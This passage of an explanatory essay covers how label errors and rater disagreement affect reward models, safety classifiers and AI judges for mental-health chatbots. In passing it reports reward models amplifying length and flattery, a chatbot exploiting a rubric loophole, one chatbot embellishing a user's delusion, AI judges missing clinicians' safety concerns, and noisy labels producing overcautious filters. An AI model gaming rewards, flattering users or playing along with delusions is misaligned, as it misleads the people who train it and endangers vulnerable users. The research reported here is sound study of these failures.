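Systematic errors push labels in the same direction. If psychiatrists tend to pick the longer reply when they are unsure, the reward model learns to score longer replies higher, and more choices from the same psychiatrists reinforce that bias. A chatbot trained on those scores then writes longer replies whether or not they help anyone. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that this last stage amplifies a reward model's errors, because training favors any reply that scores highly.

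### Experiments with swapped preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how quickly reward models get worse as random label errors increase. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in up to half of 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models of two sizes, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

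The average gap between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16 per cent of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. In the example with the psychiatrists, it halves at about 19 per cent. Yet with 10 per cent swapped, accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly notice the effect.

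With 10 per cent of labels swapped, the reward model reversed its preference on 11 per cent of test pairs. Accuracy changed much less, so nearly as many pairs must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The models also relied more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no added swaps to 0.29 when 30 per cent of labels were swapped.

Wu then had a chatbot write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the highest-scoring reply, and evaluated the selected replies with the model trained without swaps. The benefit of selection shrank as the swaps increased, and at 50 per cent the selected replies were no better than random picks. Every reward model's top scores nevertheless rose as the number of replies to choose from grew, even when the selected replies did not improve.

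The judge in this test was also trained on imperfect labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39 per cent of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, close to the 37 per cent of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers. Some of that "noise" probably reflects differences in taste. Experiments that add errors to existing data start from an unknown error rate. If 30 per cent of the labels are already wrong, swapping a random 10 per cent raises the total only to 34 per cent.

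*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how two kinds of label noise affect reward models. On RewardBench, a standard test, accuracy fell from 84.3 per cent without added noise to 80.4 per cent when 25 per cent of the training labels were random. About half of those random labels would have favoured the right reply by chance, so this is comparable to reversing 12 or 13 per cent of the labels. When the researchers shifted the labels systematically, accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent.

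A shift of this sort presumably resembles a strict rater who marks everything down by the same amount, which leaves most replies in the same order. But systematic errors are dangerous when they depend on the reply's content, such as a preference for length or flattery. Wu cites work by Shapira and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can amplify flattery if the raters are biased towards it.

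Real mistakes are also more common on some items than others. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the signal was nearly destroyed. Swapping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made errors more likely on some items than others and found that direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot without a reward model, lost accuracy sharply as errors increased.

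A developer can sometimes use a model to find bad labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25 per cent of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with its reward model's scores, and a chatbot trained on the altered labels improved more than one trained on the originals. Wu caused damage by swapping a similar share, and the results probably differ because of which labels were changed. A clearly higher score for the rejected reply is some evidence that the label is wrong, but a close score is not.

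### Errors in a safety classifier

Random mistakes do less harm to a classifier if they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose raters mislabel 10 per cent of safe replies and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. If a certain type of reply is unsafe 70 per cent of the time, raters will label it unsafe 66 per cent of the time. A classifier that blocks replies that are more likely to be unsafe than safe would still block it.

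If raters instead miss 40 per cent of unsafe replies and never make the opposite mistake, only 42 per cent of the labels for that type will be "unsafe", and the classifier will let it through. It will block a type of reply only if at least 83 per cent of those replies are unsafe. The developer can correct for this by lowering the threshold, but only after finding out how often the raters miss unsafe replies.

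Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, corrupted random shares of the labels in a set of 127,465 examples and trained two classifiers on each version. Their scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of items it flags that are actually harmful.

| Labels corrupted | None | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier | 83.0 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
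| Smaller classifier | 80.0 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

The larger classifier lost only 2.5 F1 points when almost a third of its labels were corrupted. But filters usually have to keep false alarms rare. When limited to one false alarm per 100 harmless items, the same classifier caught 44.8 per cent of harmful ones, even without added label errors. Na's noise results are all F1 scores, so bad labels could reduce performance more under that limit.

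Expert datasets are also far smaller. If a developer trains on 1,000 expert examples, hints as indirect as the long sleeves may well appear in no more than five of them. At a random error rate of 20 per cent, there is a 6 per cent chance that most of those five labels will be wrong, whereas with 500 examples of the same kind of message, most would almost certainly be right.

When developers check existing safety labels, the errors they find are often harmless content labelled as harmful. For *Protect* (2025), a stronger "teacher" model relabelled the training data and changed about 21 per cent of the labels, mostly from "failed" to acceptable. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examined harmful content that a classifier had apparently missed in public tests, and judged that 77 per cent of the cases were mislabelled. The mislabelled cases included exaggeration that no reader would take literally and harmless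 jokes about demographic groups.

Both findings come from developers whose products look better if the labels were wrong. If the findings are right, a classifier trained on such labels will be overcautious, and a test with the same bias will count its overcautious answers as correct.

The accuracy of *SafeLens* (2026), a filter for video, rose from 73.9 to 76.7 per cent after the researchers removed training examples whose labels seemed to do more harm than good. Those labels came from an automated process, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have discarded some correct ones. In a set labelled by psychiatrists, the same procedure could remove a minority view along with the mistakes.

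The mix of safe and unsafe examples affects how strict a classifier is, even if every label is correct. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that became more permissive when its developers doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced set. A developer who collects ten harmless conversations for every dangerous one may therefore unintentionally train a lenient filter.

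### Majority votes

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask more people. Suppose each psychiatrist judges 75 per cent of replies correctly and their mistakes are independent. In a panel of three, all three are right 42.2 per cent of the time (0.75³) and exactly two are right another 42.2 per cent (3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so the majority is right 84.4 per cent of the time. With five psychiatrists, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

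The table also shows the cost, assuming five minutes per rating at $100 an hour. In the last two columns, each psychiatrist is still right 75 per cent of the time overall, but their mistakes are no longer independent.

| Raters | Cost per reply | All replies equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | $25 | 84.4% | 78.4% | 75.0% |
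| 5 | $42 | 89.6% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| 7 | $58 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 75.0% |

In the "half easy, half hard" column, psychiatrists label 95 per cent of the easy replies correctly and 55 per cent of the hard ones. Extra raters add almost nothing on the easy half, where one is nearly enough, and raise accuracy only slowly on the hard half. In the last column, a quarter of the replies contain slang that none of the psychiatrists knows. They all get those replies wrong, so adding more raters like them would not correct the labels.

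More votes can make a label worse. If each psychiatrist has a 40 per cent chance of reading a subtle message correctly, the majority vote of three psychiatrists is right 35 per cent of the time.

### Averages and the price of reliability

For scores on a scale, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average as kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r], where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. If the total variation in one rater's scores is 1, real differences between replies account for r of it and the rater's error for 1 − r. Averaging k independent raters leaves the variation from real differences unchanged but divides the variation from error by k, so the reliable share becomes r ÷ [r + (1 − r)/k], which equals the formula above.

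If r is 0.3, about the level that Jafari and colleagues found among psychiatrists, nine raters give a reliability of 0.79 and ten give 0.81, so a developer who wants 0.8 needs ten. If each rater spends five minutes on a reply and is paid $100 an hour, ten raters cost $83 per reply, or $30,000 for 360 replies. Reaching 0.7 would take six raters and cost $50 per reply.

The number of raters needed depends heavily on r. If a clearer rubric raised r from 0.3 to 0.6, three psychiatrists would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.8, at a cost of $25 per reply. If r were 0.087, the figure for boundaries in the psychiatrists' study, a developer would need 42 psychiatrists to reach the same reliability, at $350 per reply. The developer would almost certainly do better to spend the extra money on improving the questions than on 39 more psychiatrists.

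A reliability of 0.8 means that averages from another similar panel would correlate with these at about 0.8. The averages could still be wrong, because the formula counts any mistake that all the psychiatrists share as a real difference between replies.

### When raters belong to camps

Averaging causes a different problem when raters disagree on principle. Psychiatrist A gave many replies a 4 for boundaries where Psychiatrist C gave a 2. The average is 3, a score neither chose. If half of all psychiatrists sided with A and half with C, a larger panel would average 3 more reliably.

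A majority vote produces a label that somebody chose, but the label may depend on who was on the panel. Suppose 60 per cent of psychiatrists think a chatbot must always ask about self-harm and 40 per cent think a direct question would drive some users away. Random panels of three would side with the larger group 65 per cent of the time, and panels of five 68 per cent. If a different panel judges each conversation, about a third of the labels will follow the smaller group's standard, and the chatbot will learn from a random mix of the two policies.

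A panel of several hundred would nearly always side with the majority, so its labels would be consistent, but the other 40 per cent of the profession would have no influence on them. Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice because it determines which mistakes the system makes and which users bear the risk. Strict rules on boundaries, for example, may protect a user who would otherwise rely too much on a chatbot, but put off someone who has no access to a therapist.

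### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different things about the same patient. For three psychiatrists who label replies safe or unsafe, their method works like this:

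1. Make a first guess at each reply's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Calculate how common unsafe replies are, how often each psychiatrist says "unsafe" about an unsafe reply, and how often she says it about a safe one.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is unsafe.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing. A reply that is 70 per cent likely to be unsafe counts as 0.7 of an unsafe reply and 0.3 of a safe one.

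Suppose 20 per cent of replies seem to be unsafe after a few rounds. The first psychiatrist correctly identifies 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe replies. Her two colleagues each identify 60 per cent of the unsafe replies and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. She calls a particular reply unsafe, and both colleagues call it safe.

If the reply is unsafe, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is safe, the chance is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.0162. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.0288 and 0.0130. The reply therefore has a 69 per cent probability of being unsafe, although a majority vote would have labelled it safe.

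The method needs raters who label some of the same replies, and enough labels from each rater to estimate their error rates. It also assumes that every reply has one true label, that a rater's error rates are the same for all replies of a given kind, and that raters err independently. If two psychiatrists miss the same slang, their agreement may raise their estimated accuracy and lower that of a third who understands it.

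When raters fall into camps, developers should worry that the method may treat a difference of opinion as error. If C consistently gives a 2 where the others give a 4, the method would in effect translate C's 2 into a 4. This is the right correction if C misread the scale. But if C believes that every reply needs a disclaimer, the method has removed a considered opinion from the data and recorded it as C's error rate.

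### More items or more raters per item?

A developer with $10,000 can buy 1,200 five-minute ratings at $100 an hour. That is enough to rate 1,200 replies once, 400 replies three times or 120 replies ten times.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied this choice for training data, when cheap online labour had just made repeated labelling practical. It concluded that buying extra labels selectively is worthwhile, and that the benefit is substantial for some combinations of label quality and cost. For example, a developer could ask two psychiatrists about each reply and bring in a third only if they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority of three, but if each psychiatrist is right 75 per cent of the time and they err independently, the average reply needs 2.4 ratings instead of 3.

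When comparing models, the best split between more documents and more ratings per document depends on what the developer wants to know. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many. This makes sense for an average score, because each new document reduces the uncertainty from both documents and raters, while another rating of the same document reduces only the uncertainty from raters.

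That argument assumes that items are free. If they are not, a standard result from sampling theory gives the best number of raters per item for estimating an average:

raters per item = √[(cost of an item ÷ cost of a rating) × (1 − r) ÷ r]

If a clinician's scenario costs $133, a rating costs $8.33 and r is 0.3, the best number of ratings per scenario is about six. If the developer takes replies from existing logs at almost no cost, one rating per reply is best, as long as the ratings are spread over many raters.

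In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked how many ratings it takes to tell a better model from a worse one. They simulated ratings that resembled five real datasets, including DICES, the set of safety ratings by large groups. On each item, the better model's answers followed the human split of opinion exactly, and the worse model's followed a distorted version. They then checked whether a statistical test would detect the difference, using totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item.

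For every collection, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters are often too few. At the rates used here, 1,000 expert ratings would cost about $8,300 and, with more than ten raters each, cover fewer than 100 replies.

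However, the recommendation depends on the measure. If a model only has to match the majority label, adding items usually helps more than adding raters. Many raters are worth paying for if the model should reproduce the range of opinion, since three people can't show whether psychiatrists split 50 to 50 or 80 to 20 on a reply. The simulated models also gave as many answers to each item as there were raters, whereas a safety filter normally gives one. A developer testing such a filter against majority labels has less reason to hire ten psychiatrists.

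Results also depend on who the raters are, because a strict rater is strict on every item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for a set of comments labelled for toxicity. Few developers could find and pay 100 psychiatrists to rate the same reply.

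### Labels that keep the disagreement

A developer can train on all the ratings of an item instead of reducing them to one label. If two of three psychiatrists call a reply unsafe, a classifier can train on a target of 67 per cent instead of "unsafe". A reward model can likewise train on each rater's choice between two replies. A two-to-one vote then implies a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.7, whereas a single majority label would make the preference look unanimous.

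This method records that raters disagreed, but not why. It is also very imprecise with three raters. If two of the three call the reply unsafe, that result is compatible with anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent of psychiatrists calling it unsafe.

The developer can instead model each rater separately. Gordon and colleagues published a method for this, called jury learning, in 2022, and Jafari and colleagues recommend it. A model predicts how each annotator would label a new item. The developer chooses the make-up of a panel, for example four psychiatrists who put safety first and four who stress engagement, and the system predicts how that panel would decide.

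Training a separate model for each rater can also preserve differences in how raters reason. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while C's were almost unrelated (0.05). Averaging their scores mixes these two ways of judging a reply. But each rater has to label enough items to train a model, and someone still has to choose the raters.

If developers also record each expert's outlook, a crisis line could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger. This is harder for a general chatbot because it may be unclear whether a user is in crisis or just curious. Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review, which doesn't require deciding who is right.

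### Discussion and written policy

Discussion can correct an oversight, but ten minutes with three psychiatrists costs $50, so a developer would probably reserve it for replies the psychiatrists disagree about. Jafari and colleagues object that settling disagreements this way assumes there is a correct answer that discussion can reveal. They add that in a dispute like the one over boundaries, one expert would have to give up a clinical philosophy.

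Another of Wu's experiments suggests that people's explanations after the event can be unreliable. Fifty people recruited online chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then justified some of their choices. In 200 cases, they were shown the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not object in 91 per cent of those cases, and some praised the rejected reply. Psychiatrists might notice the switch more often, since they would be judging matters they know well. Even so, a developer should have raters write down their reasons when they make their choices, and show them the original replies before any discussion.

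A written policy can settle disputes that raters can't resolve through discussion. VERA-MH, for example, has a rule about chatbots that never mention being an AI. With such a rule, one rater might be enough to check each reply, and the cost of setting the rule is spread over all the labels that follow.

The policy may still be wrong, but outsiders can read it and object to it, which they can't do with an average. A policy can also allow for different standards. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a third label, "Controversial", for borderline content that whoever runs the filter can treat as safe or unsafe. The developer should also keep the individual ratings, because otherwise a change of policy may mean paying the psychiatrists to read everything again.

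## Can fewer expert hours or AI judges do the work?

At $100 an hour, it costs $83 to have ten psychiatrists each spend five minutes on a chatbot reply, and a developer may need labels for thousands of replies. The developer can save some of that money by choosing more carefully what the psychiatrists read, or by giving part of the work to lower-paid people or to a model. Each of these methods can also remove the expert judgement the developer is paying for.

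### Choosing what the experts see

A classifier learns very little from most replies. If two psychiatrists both call 920 of 1,000 replies safe, they have spent most of their time on easy cases. Active learning is a way to find the replies a classifier would learn most from. The developer trains the classifier on a small labelled set, then uses it to estimate how likely each unlabelled reply is to be unsafe. The psychiatrists label the replies with estimates closest to 50 per cent, the developer retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats. Other versions pick replies that differ from one another, so that the psychiatrists don't label many near-copies of the same message.

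In August 2025, Google described a version for detecting unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a large pool of advertisements using a written description of the policy. The system then finds very similar advertisements that received different labels, and experts decide those cases. Google trains the model on some of the experts' labels, tests it on the others, and repeats the process. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), an outside summary of Google's post of the same name, reports that 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 from crowdworkers. Agreement with experts then improved by 55 to 65 per cent for a model with 3.25 billion parameters.

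Those percentages are relative. Google reports that the small set raised the model's kappa with the experts from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one, still far below the experts' kappa with one another of about 0.8.

Google also changed the labellers and the advertisements at once, so the published comparison can't rule out that experts would have done nearly as well with 450 advertisements picked at random.

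The saving in money is smaller than the saving in labels. If a crowd label costs 8.3 cents, 100,000 of them cost $8,300. If an expert needs a minute for each advertisement, 450 labels cost $750 at $100 an hour, or $2,250 with three experts on each. The number of labels falls more than 200-fold, but the bill falls only elevenfold with one expert and less than fourfold with three. (The "10,000x" in the title is Google's figure for its production systems.)

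Active learning does not always beat random selection. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of active learning for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Each version started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. None was reliably better than random selection. With human labels, the version that most often did best averaged 0.658 across the rounds on the study's measure of accuracy, compared with 0.647 for random selection.

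Earlier filtering probably explains much of this. A language model had already discarded more than 90 per cent of the original 277,902 comments as unrelated to immigration, so much of the selection was done before active learning began. In a raw log where only one reply in twenty is unsafe, random selection would waste far more of a psychiatrist's time.

Disagreement between models is another way to find difficult items. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used it to improve a codebook, the written definitions and rules that annotators follow, for labelling what tutors do in recorded lessons. Two experts had spent six months on the codebook, with weekly meetings to label examples and argue about them. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. They scored the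 disagreement on each utterance as

disagreement = −(sum over labels of p × log₂ p) ÷ log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a label and n is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six agree, 0.25 if they split five to one, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if each picks a different label.

Experts then labelled some of the high-scoring utterances and explained their reasons, and a language model rewrote the codebook to match. Models using the new codebook agreed with the experts' settled labels 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for models using the old one, which had taken six months to develop. He and colleagues estimate that the rewrite took a few more hours of expert time.

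The six-month codebook may have done worse because its writers were also its users. Two people who discuss a difficult case every week can remember what they decided, but a model has only the text. The new codebook is still far from fully replacing the experts, since the models got more than a third of the labels wrong by the experts' standard.

Both methods miss cases where the models are confident but wrong. If no model recognizes a slang term for self-harm, they will all label the message safe, and no psychiatrist will see it. A developer can guard against this by also sending the experts some randomly chosen items. The developer also needs these items to estimate how common unsafe replies are, because cases chosen for their difficulty are not representative.

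Experts are also less reliable on hard replies, and adding more raters improves accuracy only slowly. A developer who sends experts only the hard replies pays for fewer labels, but each label is less reliable than experts' labels usually are.

### Students, crowdworkers and other non-specialists

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) compared how crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert labelled German restaurant reviews. The task was to identify which aspects of the restaurant a sentence mentions, such as food or service, and whether the opinion is favourable. The researchers measured agreement and trained models on each set of labels, which is a more useful test than agreement if the labels are for training.

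A cheaper source can fail when annotators misread the instructions. Here, three students from a larger group labelled each sentence, and the majority vote set the label. Two students in the larger group wrongly gave every aspect a label. For a sentence such as "The soup was cold", they would have marked service, price and atmosphere as neutral instead of leaving them blank. One such student is outvoted, but if both label the same sentence, their mistake becomes the label. A short qualifying test would have caught the misreading before anyone paid for 200 sentences.

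The "expert" here was a doctoral student who knew the labelling scheme and had helped to produce the original labels. The student reviewed 1,435 of them and changed or removed 102 (7 per cent). Reviewing is quicker than labelling from scratch, but people may accept an existing label too readily, particularly if they worked on it themselves. Labelling restaurant reviews also requires no professional knowledge, so the comparison is mostly about training and care and cannot show whether a student could replace a psychiatrist.

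The study by Hakimi and colleagues included a more independent check, in which a specialist relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 per cent of the comments (a kappa of 0.73), and on 96.3 per cent of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. For a task like this, a developer could accept the unanimous labels and pay the specialist to read only the comments on which the crowdworkers disagreed.

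The crowdworkers needed a well-designed question to reach that level. In a first trial, they had to decide in one step whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.175. The researchers then split the decision into two steps, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if it did, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. In the next trial, alpha was 0.49. The two statistics are similar enough to compare, though the comments may have differed in difficulty.

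Clinicians can also help write questions for raters without clinical training. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, asked three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists how a chatbot should respond to someone with psychosis, and turned their advice into seven yes-or-no questions. Two raters with no clinical training answered the questions for 64 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Their agreement was much higher than that of the three psychiatrists who used eight scales in the study by Jafari and colleagues. But clinicians did not rate the same replies, so it is unknown whether a psychiatrist would have given the same answers.

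### Labels from a model

Labels from a model cost far less than labels from people. Hakimi and colleagues paid $316 for 3,800 crowdworker labels, including the platform's fee, and $4.10 for the same number from GPT-5.2. They trained four small classifiers on each set and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and non-hostile comments.

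| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowdworkers | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

With equal numbers of labels, the classifiers did about as well on GPT-5.2's labels as on the crowdworkers', except for one that did better on GPT-5.2's. Labeling the whole pool with GPT-5.2 cost less than a tenth of what the crowdworkers had cost for part of it. Three of the four classifiers improved with the larger set of labels, but the fourth got worse, and Hakimi and colleagues do not claim that more labels always help.

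This comparison could have used better human labels. Only one crowdworker labelled each training comment, and the paid time averaged about ten seconds per label. At that speed, a specialist paid $100 an hour would have labelled the 3,800 comments for about $1,000. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that expert labels could change the result.

GPT-5.2, like the crowdworkers, needed the two separate questions. It labelled 30.2 per cent of the pool hostile when asked for a single verdict, but only 21.8 per cent when asked two questions. The single question seems to have led it to label any unpleasant comment that mentioned immigration as an attack on immigrants. Even with two questions, it flagged far too many comments about border control, at a rate 49 percentage points above the human rate.

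Classifiers trained on a model's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With crowdworker labels, classifiers were more than 90 per cent confident in 2 to 14 per cent of their errors. That rose to 11 to 30 per cent with the full set of labels from GPT-5.2, and 21 to 39 per cent with labels from the open model Qwen3.5. Many moderation systems send only doubtful cases to a person, so no one would review these errors.

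Hakimi and colleagues still needed people to label the test set. Several crowdworkers labelled its 1,200 comments for about $100, and without these human labels the researchers could not have judged how good the cheap labels were.

### Rules for a model to apply

Experts can also write the standard and leave the labelling to a model. Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method for training a chatbot to be harmless. The "constitution" was a short list of principles in plain English. In the first stage, the chatbot answered provocative requests, criticised its answers against a principle, and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used those choices to train the reward model in place of human preference judgements about harm, but still used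 human judgements about helpfulness.

Developers now do something similar with rubrics. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, an AI judge grades them against a rubric, and the scores serve as the reward in training. In the example of the man in long sleeves, training would favour the reply that asks about self-harm over the one about the journal, and no psychiatrist would have to read either reply.

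The savings depend on how widely a rubric applies. A clinician's rubric costs about $30 in expert time. If the developer uses it to score 1,000 replies to the same prompt, the expert's work costs three cents a reply. But the rubric works only for that prompt, while a general principle takes more thought to write and applies to other prompts too.

The experts' remaining work is harder than labelling. They have to decide what matters and how much, test the rules on cases where they might fail, and check a sample of the judge's marks. They also have to revise the rules when the chatbot learns to exploit a loophole. A chatbot rewarded for asking about self-harm, for example, may learn to ask someone who only wants a recipe. The psychiatrist who wrote the criterion meant it only for worrying messages, but she may not have written that down.

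He and colleagues tested different ways of getting such rules from experts. When experts answered general questions about where a label applied, without seeing the transcripts, the best resulting codebook reached 60.5 per cent. Labelling real cases and explaining the decisions gave the 64.9 per cent already mentioned. This fits the experience with ripple-down rules, where pathologists also explained one case at a time. Two automatic methods for improving the instructions without expert help did worse than the unrevised codebook.

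### AI judges and mental health

All these rules need a judge that applies them correctly. In mental health, the results depend heavily on the question.

Reese and colleagues had three AI judges answer their seven questions about 64 chatbot replies. Four chatbots had each replied to 16 messages based on published descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations. Agreement with the labels the two human raters had settled on was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (kappa 0.75), followed by Qwen (0.68) and Kimi K2 (0.56). A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges did not improve on Gemini alone.

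Gemini matched the human labels perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. But the kappa for the majority vote was only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion, and embellishment is the danger that makes psychosis a special concern. In one case, a user wrote that green shadows were trying to kill him and take his powers, and Llama suggested that he put up a physical or metaphysical barrier.

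The 0.34 comes from only 64 replies, so it is imprecise, and it may be low partly because few of them embellished a delusion. But the pattern makes sense, since a judge can find a referral in the text but has to work out what an embellishment would mean to someone who believes in the shadows. The test also included no messages from people without psychosis, so we can't tell from it whether the judges would wrongly object to a reply that played along with a novelist.

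*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found the same weakness in a small trial on adolescent mental health. The AI judge gave the same label as an expert on 77 per cent of 30 replies (95 per cent interval roughly 59 to 88). Most of the disagreements arose where the expert had inferred a meaning that the words did not state, as in the long sleeves example.

CounselBench, published in 2025, tested AI judges against a much larger group of clinicians. A hundred mental health professionals made 2,000 evaluations of answers by language models and human therapists to questions from a public counselling forum. The professionals often flagged safety problems, especially medical advice that the writer should not have given. Language models used as judges consistently overrated answers written by models and missed safety concerns that the professionals had raised.

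In MentalAlign-70k, the collection of ratings by Badawi and colleagues, experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges rated ten replies to each of 1,000 conversations on seven qualities, from 1 to 5. The judges' average scores for empathy were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts'. Their average scores for safety were only 0.12 to 0.25 points higher, a gap that Badawi and colleagues describe as low.

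The experts' safety marks averaged about 4.7 out of 5, so a judge's average could exceed theirs by only about 0.3, which makes the small gap misleading. A better measure is how many points each judge deducted from 5. The table compares these deductions and includes the intraclass correlation for consistency.

| Judge | Experts' average deduction for safety | Judge's average deduction | Consistency, safety | Consistency, guidance |
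|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.685 | 0.881 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.480 | 0.849 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.377 | 0.855 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.259 | 0.948 |

The o4-mini judge deducted so little that it must have missed at least 88 per cent of what the experts deducted for safety. It was also the most consistent of the four judges with the experts on guidance, so a developer who compared them only on guidance would have chosen the one that was worst for safety.

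The narrow range of safety marks is another, more innocent explanation for the low consistency on safety. The experts' average marks for the nine chatbots ranged from 4.46 to 4.96 on safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 on guidance. A narrow range lowers the coefficient, but it would not explain the missing deductions.

The human marks are also imperfect. Experts spent 5 to 10 minutes on each conversation, reading ten replies and giving 70 marks. The total of 80 to 170 hours allows only one such review per conversation, so some deductions may be one hurried person's opinion. All four AI judges are also older models, and their successors may be better at spotting risks. To find out, a developer would need more expert time to repeat the comparison.

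Agreement among AI judges doesn't show that their grades are correct. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three judges from different companies used physicians' rubrics to grade 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Their rankings of the models had a rank correlation of at least 0.92, which means that any two judges put about 96 per cent of the pairs of models in the same order. The ranking is therefore repeatable, but the judges would agree just as closely if they all overlooked the same hints in the conversations. *MHSafeEval* (2026), another test of chatbots as counsellors, acknowledges that its AI judges may miss subtle clinical failures.

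### Matching an unreliable standard

Developers usually defend an AI judge by showing that it matches a human consensus, but the value of that evidence depends on how accurate the consensus is. Suppose a panel labels 80 per cent of replies correctly, and a judge agrees with the panel on 85 per cent. The judge could be right on as many as 95 per cent of replies, if it disagrees only where the panel is wrong, or as few as 65 per cent, if it disagrees only where the panel is right.

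A judge that copied all this panel's mistakes would agree with it on every reply, compared with only 80 per cent for a perfect judge. A developer who picked the judge with the highest agreement would therefore pick the less accurate one.

Scores on a scale have a similar limit. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.525. A judge that scored every reply at its true quality would therefore correlate with that average at only √0.525, or about 0.72. A higher correlation would be a sign of luck or shared bias. Replies may also have no true quality to measure when raters disagree on principle, as psychiatrists A and C may have done about boundaries.

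Developers also tend to score an AI judge against the experts' consensus but the experts against one another, which favors the judge. A consensus contains fewer individual mistakes than one person's labels, so almost any competent rater will match it better. In the TikTok study, the specialist's kappa was 0.73 with the crowd's majority but averaged 0.65 with individual crowdworkers. The VERA-MH judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus, while the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, but this doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician. A fair comparison has to measure the judge and each clinician against the same people.

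### A test for replacing annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned that idea into a procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators and a sample of perhaps 50 to 100 items.

1. The annotators and the AI label the same items independently.
2. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whose label is closer to those of the remaining annotators, the AI's or the absent person's.
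3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
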